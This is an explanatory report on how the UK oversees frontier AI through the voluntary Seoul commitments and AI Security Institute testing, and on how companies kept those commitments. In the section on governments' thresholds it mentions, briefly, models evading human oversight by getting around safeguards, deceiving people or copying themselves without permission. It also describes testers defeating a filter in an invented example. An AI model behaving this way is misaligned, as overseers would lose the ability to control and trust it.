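# How the United Kingdom oversees frontier AI without a statute: the Seoul commitments and AI Security Institute testing

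## How Britain came to rely on voluntary promises from AI companies

The United Kingdom has no law that obliges developers of the most capable AI models to assess them for severe risks, submit them for government testing or report serious incidents, so British oversight depends on the companies' consent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised to publish policies for managing severe risks and to act on them. Several developers also let the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, test new models before public release. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Ministers promised a bill on the most powerful models in July 2024 but have still not introduced one, while the European Union, California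 and New York have put binding duties on many of the same companies.

British ministers and officials call these models "frontier AI". In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government defined them as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models. The models covered by this definition change as the technology advances, and those at the frontier in 2023 are now far behind it. This is harmless in a policy paper but would be awkward in a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether a duty applies to it. Within a week, the government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the term was disputed, and it included narrow, single-purpose systems with high potential for harm in the new institute's scope.

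### What binds a company and what does not

Four kinds of instrument come up repeatedly in British policy on frontier AI, and only the statutory duty has legal force against a company.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise. A developer that promised in Seoul to publish a safety policy and then missed the deadline would face bad press and irritated ministers, but no fine or court case.

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, and courts normally will not enforce it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has one with Google DeepMind for research. If the company stopped cooperating, AISI could protest or end the partnership, but it could not sue.

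Guidance is advice from a public body about good practice. In *Emerging processes*, for example, the government described nine safety practices and warned readers not to treat them as policy "that must be enacted". A developer can ignore all nine without breaking any rule. An Act of Parliament can give guidance more force by treating a company that follows it as having met its legal duties, but no Act does this for the nine practices.

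A statutory duty comes from an Act of Parliament, which usually also sets an enforcer and a penalty. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, for example, online platforms must protect users from illegal content. If a platform fails to do so, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An Act can also give a public body statutory powers, such as the power to demand documents or access under threat of a fine, but AISI has no such powers.

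### How a British law is made

At the start of each session of Parliament, the monarch reads out the King's Speech, which ministers write and which lists the laws they plan to propose. The list is not binding. To pursue one of these laws, a minister must introduce a bill, or draft law, in the House of Commons or the House of Lords. Members of each House debate the bill's general principles, examine it in detail and vote on changes.

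Members of the Lords, most of whom are appointed, can amend a government bill, but the Commons must agree to the amendment, and a government with a majority there can usually remove it. Peers still propose amendments that have no hope of passing, because a minister must answer them in debate and ministers sometimes offer a weaker version of their own. Once both Houses agree on a text, the monarch gives Royal Assent, now a formality, and the bill becomes an Act.

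Many Acts leave the detail to regulations that ministers make after Royal Assent, which Parliament can generally approve or reject but not amend. Some duties also have no effect until a minister brings them into force. An Act may therefore contain a power over AI companies that no minister has yet used.

### The decision not to legislate

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which was a formal statement of policy, not a law. It set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government left existing regulators to apply these principles in their own fields and ruled out a new AI regulator. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* names four bodies that coordinate their work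 on digital services, including AI: the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom.

Ministers kept the principles out of statute, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology. They expected to legislate later, when parliamentary time allowed, to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles, but reserved the right to drop this duty if the framework proved effective without it. The duty would not have applied to AI companies.

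The design targeted uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This makes sense for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, because a health regulator already oversees hospitals. It works much less well for a company that trains a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector until somebody uses it. Some of the gravest dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, also fall outside any ordinary regulator's remit. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged in her foreword that the risks of these models vary hugely between uses. Her answer was to monitor developments in partnership with the companies.

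The government began acquiring expertise instead of legal powers. In April 2023 it announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government with initial funding of £100 million. Later that year Sunak reported that leading AI companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and British testing of frontier models began with that pledge.

### The safety practices of October 2023

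In September 2023, Donelan asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit in Britain that November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the purpose was transparency and the exchange of good practice. *Emerging processes* came out the same day so that readers could compare the policies with it.

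The most consequential of its nine practices was "responsible capability scaling". A developer first assesses what a planned model might be able to do and what harm could follow. It then sets in advance the levels of risk it will not accept without further action, and commits to particular safeguards at each of these thresholds. Once the safeguards are in place, it assesses the remaining risk. If a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the developer should be prepared to pause development or release.

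Officials wanted these thresholds to rest on specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They admitted that the science of testing was too new for this to work reliably, and they advised developers to set thresholds cautiously low and to consult outside experts and governments. They also suggested that developers tell the government when a model met a threshold, and again after applying safeguards but before release. Thresholds set in advance later became the core of the Seoul commitments.

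The other eight practices covered external testing, information sharing, protection against model theft, vulnerability reporting, labels for AI-generated material, safety research, misuse monitoring and control of training data. A regulator could have turned several of them into rules with little redrafting. The government instead offered them as options and left each company to judge which applied to it.

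### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. The participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, along with ten companies. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

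The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair, records the outcome. Participants acknowledged that new frontier models should be rigorously assessed before and after release. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring outsiders also test the models, especially for dangers to national security and public safety, and planned to share results with one another where safe.

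The UK government presented this in its press release as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models are safe. The statement's wording suggests a more modest change. The companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but the statement doesn't commit any of them to giving a particular model to a particular tester by a particular date, and it sets no consequence for refusing.

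Participants tied each government's role in outside testing to models from developers in its own country, under its own laws, which was a further difficulty for Britain because most of the companies in the room were American. The statement preserved the right of other governments to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory, but it gave them no way to see those models first. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU built on the testing statement in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which was also non-binding.

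### A research institute without powers

Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes this as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, stayed on, and his research team became the core of the new body. Ministers offered to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money.

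*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new body three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do safety research and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers argued that the state should do this work because most evaluations of leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. They also argued that tests that touch on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

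The government said explicitly that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests. Ministers also admitted that its work would depend on access to companies' systems. The companies had pledged access to the Taskforce, but the founding document said only that the government would "seek" the same for the institute, which would have no legal means of obtaining it if a company refused.

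### From safety to security

Labour won the general election of July 2024 under Keir Starmer and kept the institute. In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and promised closer work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

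Kyle's claim that the new name reflected what the team had always done was only partly right. Weapons and cyber-attacks had been priorities from the start, but one of the four areas for evaluation in the 2023 plan was societal impacts, which included biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and effects on democracy. Bias and discrimination went to other teams in Kyle's department, while other concerns remained. AISI has published large experiments on how AI models persuade people, and Kyle warned of dangers that might come from the models themselves as well as from misuse.

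Kyle also said that AISI would test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. He gave AISI no new power to obtain the models and described its work as based on partnerships with the companies.

### Who is responsible now

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. In his first week, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI since its founding, and promoted Kanishka Narayan from junior minister to Minister for Artificial Intelligence. *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (Akin Gump, 2026) described the post as cabinet-level. More precisely, Narayan attends cabinet but is not a full cabinet minister, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

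AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In July, the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* placed AISI in the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions are compatible because the new office contains the Cabinet Office's core functions along with the prime minister's own staff. In November 2026, the institute's official page, the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, listed it as part of the Cabinet Office.

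Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported from a ministerial letter that the business department would take AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while the culture department, under Lisa Nandy, would take cyber security. Narayan serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the minister responsible for AISI also works in the department that seeks investment in AI. In July, Ball doubted that Narayan would control much of this from day to day, and feared that Burnham had spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to grasp. For AISI, though, the move looks more like a promotion, since it now sits beside the prime minister's staff.

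Ministers renamed and moved AISI without needing a vote in Parliament, because no Act established it. A later government could shrink or close it in the same way.

Narayan (2026) told Parliament in October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical specialists and that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when, he argued, Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833 that could enforce them. The comparison fits AISI only in part, because the 1833 Act gave inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI's specialists still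 need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

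## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI developers had agreed to a common set of commitments on severe risks. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework explaining which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it does then. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is about a thousand words long and has eight numbered commitments under three headings called "outcomes".

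Setting risk thresholds in advance had been optional in *Emerging processes*. In Seoul, the companies agreed to set them by a fixed date and also promised to hold back any model they could not make safe enough.

### Who signed and who did not

| Home country | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Joined by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
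| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

Officials added the last four names to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the change three days before the French summit opened.

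DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance did not sign the commitments. Alibaba and Tencent had both backed Zhipu and MiniMax but did not sign themselves. These absences matter more now than they did in 2024. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are hard to control after release.

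The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the signatories defined almost exactly as the British government had in 2023. A company whose best model is much less capable than its rivals' can therefore argue that it has nothing to assess, although it has still committed to publishing a framework. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Samsung could have made that argument when they signed.

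### Assessing risks and setting thresholds

In the text before the numbered commitments, the companies affirmed a list of existing good practices. Most of these match practices in *Emerging processes*, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Some are firmer than others. For instance, the companies agreed only to "work toward" information sharing, and they did not say with whom.

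Under commitment I, a company agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their lifecycle. This includes an assessment before deployment, but assessments before and during training are required only "as appropriate", so a developer could train a very capable model without checking it along the way and still meet the commitment. The signatories also left "deploying" undefined. Developers often use a new model internally before selling it, and if that does not count as deployment, they could delay the assessment until just before the public release.

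Under the commitments, a company's risk assessment "should consider" the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well its safeguards work. It should also consider the results of internal and outside evaluations "as appropriate". A company can therefore proceed with a model despite an alarming result from an outside evaluator if it has considered the result and disagrees with it.

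Commitment II gives companies the most discretion. Each company must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and then check whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. The commitment does not specify who decides what is intolerable, but since no outsider has to approve the thresholds, the company does. It also does not list the risks that need thresholds, so a framework that covered cyber-attacks but not biological weapons would arguably comply.

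Thresholds "should" draw on advice from trusted outsiders, fit relevant international agreements and come with an explanation and specific examples. In a footnote, the signatories allowed companies to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. They added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". That requirement is probably the most useful sentence in the document for a critic, because a threshold too vague for any model to cross clearly doesn't meet it.

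Under Commitment III, a company must "articulate" how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within its thresholds. Changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are given as examples. A company could choose other safeguards.

### The promise to hold a model back

Under Commitment IV, a company must set out what it will do when a model's risks reach a threshold, including a process for continuing only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

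In some ways this is a strong promise. It is not qualified by "as appropriate" and has no exception for commercial secrets. It covers development as well as release, so a company that discovered a danger it could not contain during training would have to stop. The signatories also did not reserve the right to proceed if a competitor had already released something just as dangerous.

The promise's conditions are much weaker. The promise applies only if the risk remains too high after the company has applied every safeguard it can, so a dangerous capability alone does not trigger it. The company also chose the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges the remaining risk, and its managers decide if its scientists disagree.

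The company can also move the threshold. The signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve" with the science, provided that they explain changes publicly. This flexibility is sensible while testing methods are immature, and in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised it. But a developer whose model exceeds the threshold could raise it, publish its reasons and release the model, and a critic would struggle to show that it had broken the commitments as written.

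The commitments are also hard to apply to models already in use. A company promises to "further develop and deploy" a model only while the remaining risk stays below the threshold, which suggests that it should switch off a hosted model it later finds too dangerous. However, the signatories did not mention withdrawal, which would be impossible for an open-weight model.

Donelan described the promise more simply in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, as companies setting thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". Her description is accurate only for the risk that remains after safeguards. A company may release a model that could otherwise help with a weapon if it judges that its safeguards prevent this.

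### Investment, accountability and transparency

Under commitment V, companies must keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk, and should have a process for checking that their safeguards still work. The signatories did not specify how much to invest. They agreed to "take into account" emerging standards, but did not agree to follow them.

In Commitment VI, companies promise to keep the first five commitments, assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for doing so, and keep their internal governance under review. The commitment appears under a heading about accountability, but the accountability is to the company's own management. An outsider can check whether a framework names a responsible executive, but has little means of judging whether that executive has enough staff.

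Commitment VII commits a company to telling the public how it is carrying out the first six, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exception for risk is easy to defend, since a detailed report on testing a model for weapons capabilities could help somebody build a weapon. The commercial exception is harder to defend, because the company itself judges whether the public benefit justifies revealing its secrets. The company should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate".

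Under commitment VIII, a company agrees to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework, so a company that involves none of them could meet the commitment by saying so.

### What "home government" means for AISI

The commitments mention home governments as possible evaluators (commitment I), advisers on thresholds (II) and recipients of confidential detail (VII). The signatories defined a home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. For eleven of the twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that is the United States. Britain helped to negotiate the commitments, but they give its AI Security Institute no special rights over any of these companies.

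An American company may still choose to work with AISI, which could count as an "independent" evaluator or a "trusted actor". The US government could also approve AISI, because commitment I extends to bodies that the companies' governments "deem appropriate". The decision rests with the company or the US government, so OpenAI could refuse to give AISI a model without breaching the Seoul text.

Google DeepMind's home government is open to dispute. The company is based in London, and the British press release listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", but the text of the commitments lists only Google. British ministers could argue that theirs is DeepMind's home government, and Google could answer that the signatory is based in California.

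The commitments also do not promise any government access to models before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let AISI test models before release, and cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to do so. Britain had an obvious chance in Seoul to get that promise in writing but did not get it.

### A test result just above the threshold

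Suppose that an American developer writes a threshold for biological weapons into its framework. It recruits novices to plan harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a pathogen. Half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine. The developer decides that the risk is intolerable, without safeguards, if the model raises the average score by 20 percentage points. A new model raises it by 22. (All the figures here are invented.)

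Under commitment II, the developer must judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. With a margin of error of five points, the true gain could be from 17 to 27 points, and the signatories did not agree on a rule for such cases. A cautious developer would treat the result as a breach. Another might run a larger study, measure a gain of 19 points and release the model.

If the developer accepts that the model is over the threshold, it follows the process it wrote under commitment IV. It might train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that blocks dangerous answers and monitor accounts for suspicious use. It then repeats the study with the safeguards on, and the gain falls to 6 points. Skilled testers find a way around the filter, which raises the gain to 18. The developer may still release the model, because 18 is below the threshold of 20. The promise to withhold the model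 applies only if no available safeguard brings the gain below the threshold, and even then the developer could raise the threshold to 25 and publish an explanation.

The commitments do not require the developer to tell anyone outside the company any of this before the launch. Afterwards it should tell the public how it applied its framework, but it may leave out details of the test that would increase risk. It should share those details with the American government "as appropriate". AISI would find out only if the developer or the American government chose to involve it.

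### No monitor, no complaints procedure and no penalty

The signatories appointed nobody to check whether they keep their commitments. An employee or a foreign government that suspects a breach has no procedure for complaining about it. A company that breaks a commitment faces no fine, and the other signatories have no agreed way to remove it from the list.

Ministers defended the agreement mainly by pointing to its reach. Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many leading companies from so many places to accept the same commitments, and said the agreement would ensure "transparency and accountability". Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access. A spokesperson answered neither question, saying instead that the agreements "speak for themselves" and set a precedent for global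 standards.

The argument that a voluntary agreement could reach more companies than a statute has some merit. Parliament would have struggled to bind a company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, and a text with penalties would probably have attracted fewer signatures. But a voluntary agreement could still have included a monitor without powers, which the companies could have accepted without any new law.

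The government also defended its approach on grounds of timing. When MPs asked in 2023 why a promised duty on regulators had not appeared, Donelan said, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that every government would eventually have to legislate but hers did not want to rush. Some of the experts quoted in the government's press release also expected law to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher leading an international report on the technology's risks, said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

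Publication is the only real check on the companies. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Journalists and MPs can judge a company against its written threshold if the company publishes it. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

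Donelan also had faith in the summits, telling The Independent that Britain had created "a long-term process to convene the world" on AI safety. The commitments depended heavily on that process because their only deadline was the French summit.

### The governments' own promise on thresholds

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The statement appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. Agreement among governments on what counts as a severe risk would have let outsiders measure each company's thresholds against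 a common standard.

The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, such as by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers gave no figure for either capability, so they offered no guidance to a developer choosing between 20 and 25 points in the invented study above.

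The governments wanted to identify where a risk becomes severe, while each company had promised to decide where a severe risk becomes intolerable. A company could therefore accept the governments' definition and still set its own threshold much higher. Zhipu, a Chinese company, had promised to set thresholds, but China attended the summit without signing the ministers' statement and so had not joined the governments' effort to define them.

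The French summit produced no shared thresholds. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's own arrangements and put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first.

### What the Paris and Delhi summits did with the commitments

At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In the copy held by the Council of the EU, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". World leaders had also only "noted" the commitments in the Seoul Declaration, issued the day the companies announced them, while they "welcomed" their own plan to cooperate on safety science. A commentary carried by eTrade for all made too much of the verb when it read the Paris wording as diplomatic language just short of ignoring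 the commitments.

More seriously, the Paris summit included no official review of which companies had published a framework, although the deadline had just arrived. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's statement. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, a British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

At the 2026 AI summit in Delhi, companies made new promises that have little to do with holding back a dangerous model. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments cover studying how people use AI in practice, as evidence for policy on jobs and other matters, and evaluating models in more languages and contexts (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a wider shift from safety towards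 adoption and development.

Governments declared in Delhi that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" remained important. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). The United States, which had refused to back the Paris declaration, supported this one, and Kak took that as a sign that the industry approved.

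Neither summit renewed, replaced or cancelled the Seoul commitments. They have no expiry date, so all twenty companies remain formally committed, but the summits no longer put pressure on them to do what they promised. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, offered in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress on promises from all the summits, including Seoul.

Several signatories have since made new pledges elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on independent audits and stronger internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This goes well beyond Seoul's "if at all" wording on outside checks, but the companies made the promise to their home government rather than to the UK.

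Britain obtained a new pledge in early December 2026, when companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III brought the parties together in Scotland. The signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stay under human control. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it was unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

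## Whether the companies kept the Seoul commitments

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories in March 2025, so most had published on time or within a few weeks. Anthropic's first policy dates from September 2023, eight months before Seoul. xAI had produced only a draft, and its finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline.

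The total was still twelve in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR also left the other two out of the twelve, though they are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

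The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has more recent evidence on two of the six. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published a framework by 3 June 2026. Unless one of the other four has done so since, the count in late 2026 is still twelve out of twenty.

The six companies that published no framework broke their promise to do so. 01.AI and MiniMax have a partial excuse for missing the deadline, because their names went on the list only three days before the summit, but that does not explain why they still published nothing in the months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU Code, whose signatories must give a framework to European regulators, so it may have an unpublished one, but that would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish.

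### What the frameworks contain

Keeping the Seoul commitments takes more than publishing a safety framework. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements. Three of those elements correspond closely to the core of the commitments: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development.

| Companies | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
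|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the twenty signatories had all three. The gaps in the first column are the most serious, because commitment II required every company to set thresholds. Naver, Nvidia and Cohere could reply that thresholds need not be based on capabilities, though Cohere's case looks the weakest of the three. Its framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but it sets no conditions for stopping anything, so it's hard to see how it meets commitment IV.

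METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a firm promise to stop and a vague one both count as "yes".

### How researchers scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the twelve companies had committed to. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and quoted the passage that justified the score. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

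The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. To see what was achievable, the researchers took the best score any of the twelve companies had achieved on each criterion. A company that matched them all would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where that company would have scored 75 per cent against a median of 20, even though internal audit and clear lines of responsibility are routine in other industries and require no scientific advances.

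Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most had almost nothing on finding unforeseen dangers. For major decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" and often left unclear who had the final say.

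SaferAI had already published ratings of five companies in July 2025. TIME reported scores of 35 per cent for Anthropic, 33 for OpenAI, 22 for Meta, 20 for Google DeepMind and 18 for xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done better in October 2024. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments.

The Future of Life Institute instead gave seven outside experts a file of evidence on nine companies and asked them for grades from A to F. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged the results. In the safety frameworks section of its July 2026 index, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Zhipu a D- and Mistral an F. Zhipu had no framework, but it got a D- partly because the experts gave it credit for having a dedicated safety team.

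These grades don't confirm SaferAI's findings fully independently, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some grades, but it doesn't excuse Mistral's missing framework. The signatories made no exception for open-weight models, and Meta's framework covers them.

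### What a low score says about a breach

Most of what SaferAI measured was not part of the Seoul agreement, so a company could score 18 per cent and still have kept all its Seoul commitments. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, for example, but no signatory had promised to have an internal audit, appoint a chief risk officer or express its thresholds as numbers. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

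A high score would not prove compliance either, because the researchers scored documents, and a company could ignore an excellent framework. The Future of Life Institute listed only Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. It cannot check such claims independently, and for Anthropic it relied on the company's own survey answer.

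Some of the low scores are relevant to the Seoul commitments. A threshold that depends on an undefined word like "severe" arguably fails the requirement that people be able to tell whether a model has crossed it. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which is much closer to a breach than a missing audit is, because the companies had agreed in Seoul to explain such changes.

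### How Anthropic changed its promise to stop

The most important revisions concern the promise to hold back a model that a company cannot make safe. Anthropic had the best-known version. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required to keep risk acceptable.

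Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In May it narrowed one of its security standards by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders.

The large change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could help an expert team to make a new biological weapon, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model and to share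 policy ideas with governments. It promises to follow the stricter recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is serious, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2024, when it signed the Seoul commitments without asking for such an exception.

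Version 3.0 also added some duties. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review these reports. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification does not replace the old policy's rules on when Anthropic had to pause.

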